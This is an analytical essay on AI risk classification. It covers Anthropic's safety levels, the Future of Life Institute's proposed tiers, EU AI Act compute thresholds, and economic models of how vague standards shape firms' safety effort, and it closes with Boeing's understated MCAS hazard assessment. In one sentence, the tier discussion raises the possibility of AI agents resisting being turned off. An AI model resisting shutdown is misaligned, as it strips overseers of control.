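The AI company Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, modelling them on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In that first version, level 1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as those that gave unreliable advice on making biological weapons. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Each higher level required stricter security and release conditions.

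The company tests its own models, and the results may not make the risk level clear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. That seems the right way to treat an uncertain result, but a company with a vague threshold could instead decide that its model doesn't need the stronger protections.

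The Future of Life Institute has proposed tiers that governments would enforce. It looks at three properties. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much supervision. Generality means a wide range of tasks, including ones the system did not train for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. The tier is the number of properties in which the system is strong, and a separate top tier depends on computation:

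| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Authorities approve a study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification |
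| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or over 10²⁰ a second in use | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better than any human at one narrow task and is in tier 1. The institute put OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 in February 2025, as general and intelligent but not autonomous. Many agents on sale in late 2026 carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they would probably be in tier 3. Their developers would have to prove mathematically that the agents never resist being turned off. Nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network, and the institute hopes AI will instead write programs that come with such proofs.

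Counting properties is simple, but it can set a stricter standard for the less dangerous of two systems. The institute lists MuZero, a program that plays board and video games, as both general and intelligent, so MuZero would be in tier 2 and need a numerical limit on its risk. The institute lists self-driving cars as autonomous but not general. A car that drives slightly worse than an expert would therefore be in tier 1 and need only an audit, even though it can kill somebody.

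The proposal could also put the two example systems in the same tier. A music recommender that predicts people's taste better than any disc jockey is strong in intelligence, at least on a literal reading, which puts it in tier 1. A reactor controller that runs without supervision is strong in autonomy, so it is in tier 1 too unless it also matches expert operators. The institute wanted to avoid this kind of result when it contrasted reactors with sandwiches. It can happen because the tiers depend on a system's capabilities, not on what it is connected to, and even an ordinary controller can cause a disaster if it runs a reactor.

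Capability tiers make more sense for the most general models, where the ability itself may be the hazard. If a model can design a dangerous virus, its intended use matters less. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and a more skilled user may get it to do more.

### Sorting by training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer has extra duties. The AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission and meet further duties, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

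The developer does the measuring, and the arithmetic is easy. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is just over. An outsider can check the figure roughly from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

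The extra 2 trillion tokens hardly make the model more dangerous. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is only part of what determines the probability and severity of harm, and the link between compute and capability keeps shifting. Better training methods produce the same capability with fewer operations. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which makes it more capable without adding to its training total. A specialised biology model might be dangerous with far less than 10²⁵ operations.

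For these reasons, compute works better as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely than as a measure of risk. False alarms are acceptable in a filter because the closer examination will correct them. The AI Act partly follows this logic. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there are no capabilities to test.

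The Future of Life Institute's cap of 10²⁷ operations is a hundred times the EU threshold. Unlike that threshold, the cap would be a ban, with no closer assessment afterwards to correct a false alarm, so even a harmless model above it would be illegal. The ban might be justified if models of that size were likely enough to escape human control, but that would have to be shown separately, because the number of operations does not establish it.

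Neither example system is a general-purpose model, and both are far below 10²⁵ operations, so the compute threshold cannot distinguish between them. The AI Act's high-risk category does not distinguish between them either, and the institute's tiers may not. They can be told apart because reactors have their own regulator.

### One model for songs and reactors

Suppose a company sells a general assistant that suggests songs to millions of people and also answers questions from the operators of a nuclear plant. Its capability tier and compute are the same in both uses, so if the tier's requirements were strict enough for the plant, they would be far too strict for suggesting songs.

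Sorting by use is difficult for a general assistant, because its maker has no single use in mind. Under the European Commission's draft, the assistant is high-risk if the company's own materials present it as good for practically anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements suggest otherwise. Oddly, the advice to reactor operators would not make the assistant high-risk, because of the nuclear exclusion, but the possibility that an employer might use it to rank job applicants could.

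It is probably better to judge the model once for dangers it poses wherever it is used, such as help with weapons, and to judge each serious use separately. People who use the model to write songs would then not have to show anything, while the plant's operator would have to show that the reactor stays safe even when the model's advice is wrong, perhaps because a separate circuit shuts it down.

Assigning a risk level is difficult because the nuclear plant's operator cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer knows little about the plant. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the suppliers will give. A nuclear operator would have to negotiate a similar agreement itself or rely on its regulator to require one.

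### A small effect on hundreds of millions of people

Suppose a video feed has 300 million users and each year causes a serious eating disorder in one in a million of them. That is 300 people a year, even though each user's risk is at the level that British nuclear regulators call "broadly acceptable" for a risk of death.

The harm would be very hard to detect. If one user in a thousand would develop such a disorder each year without the feed, that is 300,000 cases a year. A number of that size varies by about 550 from year to year by chance (the square root of 300,000), so an extra 300 cases would not be noticeable. The best way to find the effect would be an experiment that shows different feeds to randomly chosen users, but even that might miss an effect this small. Usually only the company that owns the feed can run such an experiment.

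Capability tiers and compute thresholds help little here, since a feed can do this kind of damage without being especially capable or large. Annex III of the AI Act has no entry for ordinary recommenders. The EU regulates them mainly through the Digital Services Act, which uses reach as its criterion and puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Under the 2026 amendment, officials also start from these assessments and audits when they examine AI inside such a platform under the AI Act.

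The number of users is a sensible trigger because it is easy to count and captures the part of the risk that the other methods leave out. It is only a filter, though, since a weather service with 300 million users probably harms nobody. An ordinary music catalogue may also fall outside the Digital Services Act's definition of a platform, which covers services that spread their users' content.

### A harmless system that gets tools

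The third case is a program that starts out harmless. A city's waterworks buys a chatbot that answers staff questions about maintenance manuals. A year later, an engineer connects it to the control network so that it can look up pressure readings, and some months after that lets it adjust the valves. The model and its training compute haven't changed, but a wrong answer that used to waste a few hours of staff time can now burst a water main.

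Under the AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, as the waterworks would here, can take on the provider's duties. The original maker stops being the provider of that system, but it must hand over documentation, disclose known weaknesses and allow access for testing. These obligations don't apply if the maker clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Most chatbot makers will presumably include such a statement. The waterworks would then have all the provider's duties for a model that it did not build and cannot easily inspect.

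A more basic problem is that nobody may notice when the system's purpose changes. Each step was small, and the engineer working on the valves probably wasn't considering Article 25 of the AI Act. The institute's autonomy test can detect the change, since the system can now act in the world, but only if somebody applies the test again. A safety standard for such systems should therefore require reclassification whenever a system gets a new tool or permission, because logs record these events.

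### Whether tiers are too coarse

These cases suggest a general objection to tiers, which is that they group systems with very different risks and separate systems that are nearly alike. The AI Act puts systems as different as those for exam grading and water pressure in one high-risk tier, while IEC 61508 has four levels for safety functions alone.

In the Commission's examples for electricity grids, small differences between AI systems can decide whether they are high-risk. A system that detects anomalies in the operation of a grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. It is not high-risk if it detects anomalies so that a human operator can check them, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decisions. A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk either, because it is just one precaution among several.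 A fourth system forecasts imbalances in the grid. The Commission accepts in its draft that this system's errors could disrupt the electricity supply, but does not treat it as high-risk because it lacks a direct link to harm. It is hard to see how this fits the amended Act, under which a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, as blackouts can.

Some of these examples depend on which other safeguards exist, and the draft tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The trigger therefore depends partly on residual risk, so a grid operator could cite its other safeguards as the reason nobody needs to check this one.

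Infrastructure AI is also high-risk only if a government has designated its operator as critical. The same pressure sensor could be high-risk in one city's waterworks but not in another's. Its maker may not know which case applies, since operators do not have to disclose their designation.

The usual defence of tiers is that finer assessment costs more. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 systems to assess, 20 of them dangerous, and a full assessment costs €200,000. Assessing all of them fully costs €200 million. A quick check by tier costs €2,000 per system and sends 100 of them on to a full assessment, for a total of €22 million. If the quick check misses two of the dangerous systems, the regulator has saved €178 million, or €89 million for each one missed. That saving is worthwhile if the missed systems are hiring tools that each do a few million euros of damage, but not if one of them could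 cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Coarse tiers are therefore most defensible where a mistake does little damage, which is perhaps why nuclear regulators examine each plant separately.

Defenders of fixed lists and compute thresholds also argue that these leave less room for discretion than finer assessment does. British safety cases already allow such discretion, and a well-funded operator can argue its side for months. The argument is fair for compute thresholds, where only the count of operations can be disputed. It is weaker for sorting by use, because someone, who under the AI Act usually works for the provider, still has to decide whether a task is "preparatory" or a safety function is "direct".

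## Whether a vague standard leads firms to do too little

Under the AI Act, the provider usually decides whether its own system is high-risk. If the safety standard that applies is vague, the firm also decides how safe the system has to be, at least until somebody challenges it. Critics of vague standards expect firms to use this freedom to do very little. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The standard does not fix the level of safety.
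2. The firm pays for safety measures but bears only part of the harm they prevent.
3. The firm knows more about its system than any outside reviewer.
4. A reviewer can rarely prove that a lenient reading of the standard is wrong.
5. Rivals gain if the firm chooses a strict reading.
6. So the firm sets itself a low minimum.

The premises are at least partly true of many AI companies, but the conclusion does not follow. A firm that is unsure what a court will demand may do more than it expects the court to demand, in case its estimate is too low.

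### The premises

It is easy to check whether a standard says how safe is safe enough. Many don't, including the AI Act, as Levy and Perl found. But a firm may still have a fair idea of what the words require. Drivers can more or less predict what a court will call reasonable because courts have heard so many traffic cases. An AI company has far fewer cases to go on when it decides how much testing of an agent is reasonable.

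The second premise is that the firm bears only part of the harm. Suppose a safety measure costs €10 million and prevents €50 million of expected harm, of which only €5 million would fall on the firm. A firm that cares only about profit will skip the measure, although society would gain €40 million from it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many AI harms fall on third parties, and firms have less reason to prevent a harm that is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. In one of its examples, people use an AI system to make sexual images of someone without consent, and the victim bears the psychological and social harm.

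The premise is much weaker for the music recommender. Listeners who keep hearing bad songs will cancel, so the company bears a good part of the harm and would try to fix the problem even without a standard.

A further problem is that a firm may owe more for a very large accident than it can pay. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that other distortions matter more for the major frontier developers, which control enormous assets. One is that safety research has large fixed costs, while competitors share the benefits. Another is that an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the firm that caused it would bear only part of that loss.

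*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a company provides a language model, other firms build products on it, and each side chooses how much to invest in safety. The provider invests less than would be best for society, so a moderate legal minimum on its investment helps whenever the other firms also invest something. Those firms then spend less on safety because the provider has done some of the work, but total investment does not fall. If the regulator instead puts a very strict requirement on the firms, they may stop using the language model. These results depend on the paper's assumptions, but they make the second premise more precise. The gap between private and social benefit can justify a minimum without justifying the strictest possible one.

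The third premise, that the firm knows more than a reviewer, is true of most facts about a system. The firm has the training data, the logs and unpublished test results. It also knows what further safety measures would cost, which a regulator can only estimate. But the firm may still know very little. When Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, it had not established whether the model needed them. A developer in that position cannot knowingly understate the risk, but it can decide not to investigate further.

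Good evidence on lenient readings comes from German privacy policies. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, collected more than 585,000 policies that over 75,000 firms posted between 2014 and 2021. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required these policies to give specific items of information about how the firm uses personal data and to be written in accessible language. An official can check the items against a list, but people can disagree about whether a text is accessible.

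The firms responded strongly to the precise duty. Their policies covered about 50% more topics, and a weighted count of the words devoted to disclosure rose by about 80%. Readability hardly changed, getting slightly worse on one score and slightly better on another. Both changes were at most about a tenth as large as the changes in disclosure.

This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and a policy that must contain more information is harder to write plainly, so some of the difference may come from a conflict between the two duties rather than from vagueness. But Ganglmair and colleagues found that readability held up better in German states where the data protection authority had more money per firm, and in industries that regulators had pursued before. Writing plainly should be about equally hard whatever the authority's budget, so enforcement seems to explain at least part of the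 result. A firm's lenient reading of a vague standard is hard to refute, but a regulator with enough staff is better able to do so.

If one developer spends an extra three months testing and its competitor does not, the competitor can launch first and take some of its customers. Neither would gain this advantage if both had to do the extra testing. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a race for market share that skews research spending. Several leading developers have still voluntarily adopted common safety measures, so competition does not eliminate voluntary effort, but there is little evidence on how well those measures work over the long term.

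There is also some direct evidence against the conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle AI risks, found that citing regulation is a powerful way for employees to get funding for this work. They cite laws in force and laws they expect, including the AI Act, and this works especially well in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. These laws contain plenty of vague wording, so if vagueness simply gave firms permission to do nothing, employees would not get far by citing them. However, the increased investment may still be too little.

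### Rules fixed beforehand and standards filled in afterwards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between rules and standards in law in terms of their costs. For him, the important difference is when the law gets its content. Someone works out the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator works out the content of a standard afterwards, when it judges what they did.

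A rule therefore usually costs more to write than a standard but less to use. Suppose a regulator would have to spend €2 million to find out how much testing a certain kind of AI system needs. If it instead requires "reasonable" testing, each firm has to spend €100,000 on lawyers and engineers to work out what that means. The rule is cheaper if it covers more than 20 firms, even before counting court cases. On these figures, a rule makes sense for hiring tools, which have many makers, while a standard might be cheaper for the handful of companies that train the largest models.

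Kaplow also points out that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. But rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some that they should, as compute thresholds do.

A firm may spend its €100,000 on finding the most lenient reading of "reasonable" that a lawyer is willing to defend, which doesn't bring its conduct any closer to what the legislature wanted. The comparison of costs leaves this out because it treats the money as spent on learning what the word means.

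Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, make the best case for leaving a standard vague. Firms differ in the cost of taking care, and ideally those with lower costs would take more. A single precise standard leads most firms to take exactly the level of care it requires. If firms are unsure what level is required, any extra care slightly reduces their expected liability, so those with lower costs take more care.

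In their second mechanism, a firm that doesn't know what care is reasonable for an average firm sensibly uses itself as evidence about the average. A firm that finds care cheap will therefore expect a strict standard, and one that finds it expensive will expect a lenient standard. This can be useful, because it leads firms to do roughly what suits their circumstances. But an AI company may find safety expensive because it designed its system in a hurry, and it too would sincerely conclude that the law asks for little. So the argument that vague standards produce low minimums doesn't depend on firms acting in bad faith. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci accept that high uncertainty can weaken everyone's incentive to take care.

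### How uncertainty can cause too much care or too little

The main economic model of this problem is in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Its example is a railway whose trains throw sparks that may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can reduce the risk by fitting better spark arresters or running fewer trains. A court later decides how much risk was reasonable, and if the railway took more risk than that, it pays for the whole expected harm.

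If the court's limit is at the best level for society and the railway knows it, the railway complies exactly. Uncertainty about the limit changes its decision in two ways. It might get away with a careless choice, which makes care less attractive. But more care also makes it less likely that the railway will have to pay anything, which makes care more attractive. The balance depends on the sign of

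[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*).

Here x\* is the best level of risk for society, L is the expected harm at that level, and F is the chance that a court finds the railway liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise as the railway takes more risk. The railway takes too much risk if the expression is positive and is too careful if it is negative. It can be too careful even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

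A numerical example makes this easier to follow. Suppose a law requires an AI company to do "reasonable" testing. Each unit of testing costs 1, and the fine for doing too little is 20. The company expects a court to demand 10 units, but the actual level follows a bell curve around 10. It chooses an amount of testing x to minimise

x + 20 × (the chance that the court demands more than x).

Another unit of testing is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a fine by more than five percentage points. If the standard deviation is 1, the court will very probably require between 8 and 12 units, and the company does 12.0. The chance of a fine is then only 2%, and further testing would cost more than it saves.

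With a standard deviation of 5, the company needs a bigger margin and chooses 14.8 units of testing. With a standard deviation of 7, it does no testing. The court's demand is then so hard to predict that an additional unit saves more than it costs only between about 6.4 and 13.6 units. The company would lose money on the first 6.4 units, and the later gains wouldn't make up for the loss. Its best plan with testing has an expected cost of 19.7, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 18.5.

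All this assumes that the authorities catch every violation. If they catch only half, the expected fine for doing nothing is about 10, and the company does nothing even when the standard deviation is 1. The last column of this table gives the share of violations that the authorities have to catch before testing becomes worthwhile:

| Standard deviation of the court's demand | Testing if all violations are caught | Company's expected cost | Share caught at which testing starts to pay |
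|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a precise rule) | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 61% |
| 5 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 91% |
| 7 | 0 | 18.5 | Does not pay even at 100% |

If 10 units is the right amount of testing, moderate vagueness with strong enforcement leads to too much. Vagueness leads to neglect when it is extreme, or when enforcement is too weak to make up for it. The enforcement needed rises quickly with vagueness. An agency that catches 70% of violations would get the company to test under the precise rule and under the slightly vague standard, but not if the standard deviation were 5. Precision alone doesn't help much either, since the company ignores even a clear requirement of 10 units if the agency catches 40% of violations.

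Calfee and Craswell make a similar distinction. When a firm is unsure exactly what a standard requires, taking more care makes it more likely to comply, which gives it a reason to leave a wide margin. A chance of escaping penalties that doesn't depend on the firm's conduct, for example because the agency has too few inspectors, only weakens its incentive to take care.

A bell curve is an imperfect model of a court, because with a standard deviation of 7 it implies an 8% chance that the court demands no testing. If we remove that possibility and scale up the rest of the curve, the company still does nothing, though by a narrow margin. The size of the fine matters more, since raising it from 20 to 22 would bring the company back to 14.7 units.

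It also matters that the fine is the same for a small shortfall as for a total failure to test. The jump from no fine to a fine of 20 makes a safety margin attractive, but it also explains why a company that gives up on the margin does nothing instead of, say, 5 units. Calfee and Craswell show that if a violator pays only for the extra harm its shortfall caused, uncertainty always leads to too little care. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so companies have no reason to leave a margin.

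The company's choice then depends on the rate. If it had to pay 1.25 for every unit it fell short, it would choose 9.2 units when the standard deviation is 1 and 5.8 when it is 5. At a rate of 2 it would choose 10 however vague the standard was, because the court demands more than 10 units half the time, and doubling the penalty makes up for the half when it does not. A well-designed penalty could in principle remove the effect of vagueness, but whoever designs it would need to know the right amount of testing and the chance of liability at that amount. A regulator who knew both could probably have written a precise rule.

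A regulator might instead try to make up for vagueness by demanding more, but this can lead a company to do less. If the demand has a standard deviation of 5 and its average rises from 10 to 12, the company stops testing, because meeting the stricter demand with a sufficient margin costs more than the fine.

### What firms want, and what their lawyers do

In the example, vagueness raises the company's expected cost even when it leads to more testing. The cost is 10 under a precise rule and 18.2 when the standard deviation is 5. We would expect such a company to ask for clearer rules, and many companies do. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* cites an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions. About three quarters said they would pay higher taxes for more clarity about which kinds of tax planning are acceptable.

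This suggests that firms do not always benefit from vague law. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why with a model in which enforcers pursue the worst violations first. Uncertainty makes a violation more likely to turn out to be severe, but a firm gets no reward for turning out to be much safer than required, so uncertainty hurts the firm on average.

But when enforcement is weak, a firm may have little reason to ask for clarity. If the authorities catch only half of violations, the company in the example does nothing and expects to pay about 10 whether the standard is precise or vague. Baker and Raskolnikov also describe a case in which firms gain from uncertainty. When a firm needs advance approval from a cautious regulator that accepts only proposals that look lawful by a comfortable margin, uncertainty gives a borderline proposal some chance of approval. An AI company could therefore reasonably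 want precise rules for conduct it might be sued over and vague criteria for a licence it needs.

Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, finds that less uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions. In the example, the company tests more as the standard gets vaguer, up to a point, which can be consistent with this finding if compliance means the chance of meeting the standard. As the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5, the company increases its testing from 12.0 to 14.8 units, but its chance of having done enough falls from 98% to 83%.

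He also argues that the market for legal advice reduces compliance over time. This is presumably because advisers learn which lenient readings of the law have survived and sell that knowledge to other clients. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still unclear. A reminder makes firms less confident in their lawyers' advice, but it would be risky where violations often go unpunished, since more uncertainty could then lead firms to stop trying to comply.

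Economists have often recommended raising penalties to offset the chance that a violator escapes. Raskolnikov would do this for the chance that a violation goes undetected, but not for uncertainty about what the law requires. The example supports him. If the authorities catch half of violations and the standard deviation is 1, doubling the fine to 40 brings the company back to 12.0 units. If they catch every violation and the standard deviation is 5, doubling the fine pushes the company from 14.8 to 17.6 units, even further above the 10 the court will probably want.

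### When a firm is large enough to influence the standard

The analysis so far has assumed that a company's actions don't affect what the court demands, but a large company may be able to change that demand. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that watches what firms do under a vague standard before it sets a requirement. Its example is the amount of capital that banks must hold. More capital in one bank makes the whole banking system safer, but only the bank knows what the capital costs it.

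With many small banks, a vague standard can work better than a rule. In the paper's numerical example (with the figures multiplied by 100), a high level of capital is worth 50 to the rest of society. It costs some banks 10 and others 100, and changing the level later costs 5. Nobody knows what share of banks has low costs, and every share is equally likely. The average cost of 55 exceeds the benefit, so a regulator that has to fix a single rule now will not require the high level, and the rule will achieve nothing.

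Under a vague standard, the low-cost banks start with high capital because they guess that other banks also have low costs and that the regulator will therefore be strict. The high-cost banks guess the opposite and start with low capital. The regulator then counts how many banks started with high capital, and requires it from all of them if the share is above 55%. The average gain is 7.6 per bank, after subtracting the cost of the changes made by banks that guessed wrong. In a second example, the regulator has a better idea of the share of low-cost banks from the start, so it has less to learn and the gain falls to 4.6.

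The result is different if there is only one bank. Suppose it has low costs, so the regulator would like it to hold high capital, but a later change would cost 45 instead of 5. If the bank starts low, moving it up would cost 10 for the capital and 45 for the change, a total of 55. The benefit is only 50, so a regulator that weighs costs and benefits does not require the move. The bank expects this and starts low. With a rule, the regulator would have required high capital from the start, at a cost of 10.

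Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because a few companies train the most capable models and a regulator would probably look at their practice when deciding what is reasonable. Late changes also seem expensive. If a regulator decides after a model's release that its developer should have removed dangerous material from the training data, the developer may have to retrain the model, and by then customers will have built products on it. Once every large developer has left such material in, a regulator that calls this unreasonable has to impose that expense on the whole industry.

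Two of Kotowski and colleagues' assumptions are reasons to be careful with the comparison. The first is that the regulator can order a change but cannot fine a firm for its original choice. A large enough fine would discourage firms from starting low. The second is that the regulator always announces a definite requirement eventually and enforces it perfectly. The advantage of vagueness in their model comes entirely from that later step, so a permanently vague standard has no such advantage, even when the firms are small.

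### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can hold the penalty and the cost of compliance fixed while changing only how vague the requirement is, which is almost impossible with real laws. *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) reports an experiment that comes close to the Calfee and Craswell model. Participants chose how much of an activity to engage in, and a threshold they did not control determined whether they had gone too far. The experimenters varied how much the threshold could move.

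Participants held back more than would have been best under an efficient standard when the threshold varied slightly, but did too much of the activity when it varied more. The company in the model follows the same pattern, first adding a margin and later giving up. The share of compliant choices fell steadily as the variation grew, and even the smallest amount of variation made individual behaviour erratic. Participants overcomplied only when the variation was slight, whereas the company in the worked example keeps its margin until the standard deviation reaches about 6, more than half of the expected demand. Real people may well give up sooner than a company that calculates perfectly.

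Boussalis, Feldman and Smith compared specific instructions with vague ones in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018). In an editing task, where participants needed information and guidance to do the work well, specific instructions led to better performance than a vague standard. Precision can help people who want to do good work but don't know what the person paying for it counts as good. Critics of vague standards usually have a different benefit in mind. A small company that buys an AI model and wants to use it safely could easily be in the same position as the editors, and it would do better with a checklist, with or without the threat of a fine.

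A third experiment had no penalty for breaking the rule. For *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) recruited 3,226 Americans online. About half played a game in which they moved a circle past a traffic light. They started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost one point every second until they crossed the finish line. Players were told that the rule was to wait for green, which came after 12 seconds, and that nobody would punish a violation.

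When the light went straight from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. In another group, the light turned yellow after 9 seconds, and only 39% waited for green. The share who drove through the red light was the same in both groups, so the whole difference came from people who used the yellow light as an excuse to go early, which saved them three seconds, or 15 pence. The other half of the participants rated how acceptable various choices were, and they disapproved less of moving early when the light was yellow.

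Some players also watched a previous participant before they moved. Without the yellow light, seeing someone leave at 9 seconds cut the share who waited for green from 58% to 39%, the same drop that the yellow light caused on its own. Seeing someone wait for green raised the share only to 64%. Combining the yellow light with seeing someone leave early hardly reduced compliance any further, so many people apparently need only one decent excuse to stop following a rule. If AI companies are similar, a single rival that reads a standard leniently could lower other companies' compliance more than a strict rival could raise it.

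It is not obvious that an AI company's situation is similar to that of the participants in this game. The game's written rule was clear, and the yellow light only gave participants a pretext for breaking it. An AI company under a duty to take reasonable care often has no clear rule to break. Participants also decided alone, within seconds and for pennies, whereas a company decides over months, with advice from lawyers and pressure from investors. Some participants waited even though it cost them money and nobody would have punished them for not waiting, perhaps because they felt they ought to. People in a company may feel the same way, but they also have to justify the cost to others who watch the budget.

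Other differences suggest that companies would take more care than participants in experiments. A company has a reputation and expects to deal with the same regulator for years, while a participant can leave at any time. Companies can also hire people to calculate expected penalties, so they may follow the Calfee and Craswell model more closely than students or online volunteers. If so, the strength of enforcement should affect companies even more than it affects participants.

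The German privacy policies are probably a better guide to how AI firms would behave than any of these experiments, since real companies wrote them under a real law. The companies met the precise duty and did little about the vague one, except where the regulator was well funded or had a record of enforcement. But rewriting a privacy policy in plain language costs very little compared with delaying the release of a frontier model, so AI firms would probably be more tempted to read a vague duty leniently.

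## How a firm can make its risk look smaller

The company in the testing example had to meet the same requirement whatever it built. When requirements rise with risk, a firm can also save money by getting its system treated as less risky and then complying fully with the weaker requirements.

Suppose high-risk status costs €300,000 in audits and paperwork, and a system is high-risk if it harms more than one user in 1,000 a year. A firm whose honest estimate is 1.1 in 1,000 can save €300,000 by lowering its estimate by 10%. A firm at 5 in 1,000 would have to lower its estimate by 80% to save anything. With risk levels, therefore, it is mainly firms just above a boundary that are tempted to understate their risk. If the cost instead rose in proportion to the estimate, any firm could reduce its cost by 10% by lowering its estimate by 10%. Firms near the old boundary would be less tempted, but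 every firm would have some reason to understate its risk.

A firm can make its risk look smaller by claiming a lower risk level, saying that the rule doesn't cover it, producing a lower estimate of the risk, or counting fewer of the harms. All of this can also happen innocently, since engineers make mistakes and sometimes nobody knows the true risk. Honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low, and they shouldn't get bigger when a firm has more to gain from a low figure. But checking for this pattern takes a lot of data, and accident investigators usually have only one case.

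### MCAS and the 737 MAX

The large engines of the Boeing 737 MAX tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with MCAS, a software function that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

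According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it could reduce the crew's control or add to their work. That is two classes below "catastrophic", and the usual aviation limits allow a major failure to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

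The hazard class depended on how quickly a pilot would react. Boeing assumed four seconds, which put an MCAS failure in the "major" class. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. After a little over nine seconds it would reach its limit of 2.5 degrees. In 2016 Boeing revised its hazard assessment and concluded that the failure would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a newspaper account of an official review from 2020.

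The milder class let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. In 2016 it redesigned MCAS to move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but kept the same class after pilots tried the new version in a simulator. MCAS also acted on a single sensor's reading. A stricter class would probably have made that design much harder for Boeing to justify, though it might not have prevented the crashes.

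The four seconds came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Under this guidance, test pilots allow about one second to recognise a fault and three more before they respond, so that a test doesn't assume superhuman reactions. Manufacturers seem to have then assumed that ordinary pilots would respond within the same time, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, or JATR (2019), a team from several countries' aviation authorities. The team found no studies that supported the guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

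Vagueness played a limited part. The classes have definitions, the failure rates are exact, and the four-second figure is precise, though poorly supported. But the guidance was vague about how to check whether pilots would respond as assumed, particularly with several alarms going off at once.

There is good evidence that Boeing tried to make MCAS look less important than it was. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never shared it with the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function,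 Speed Trim. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf approved the plan.

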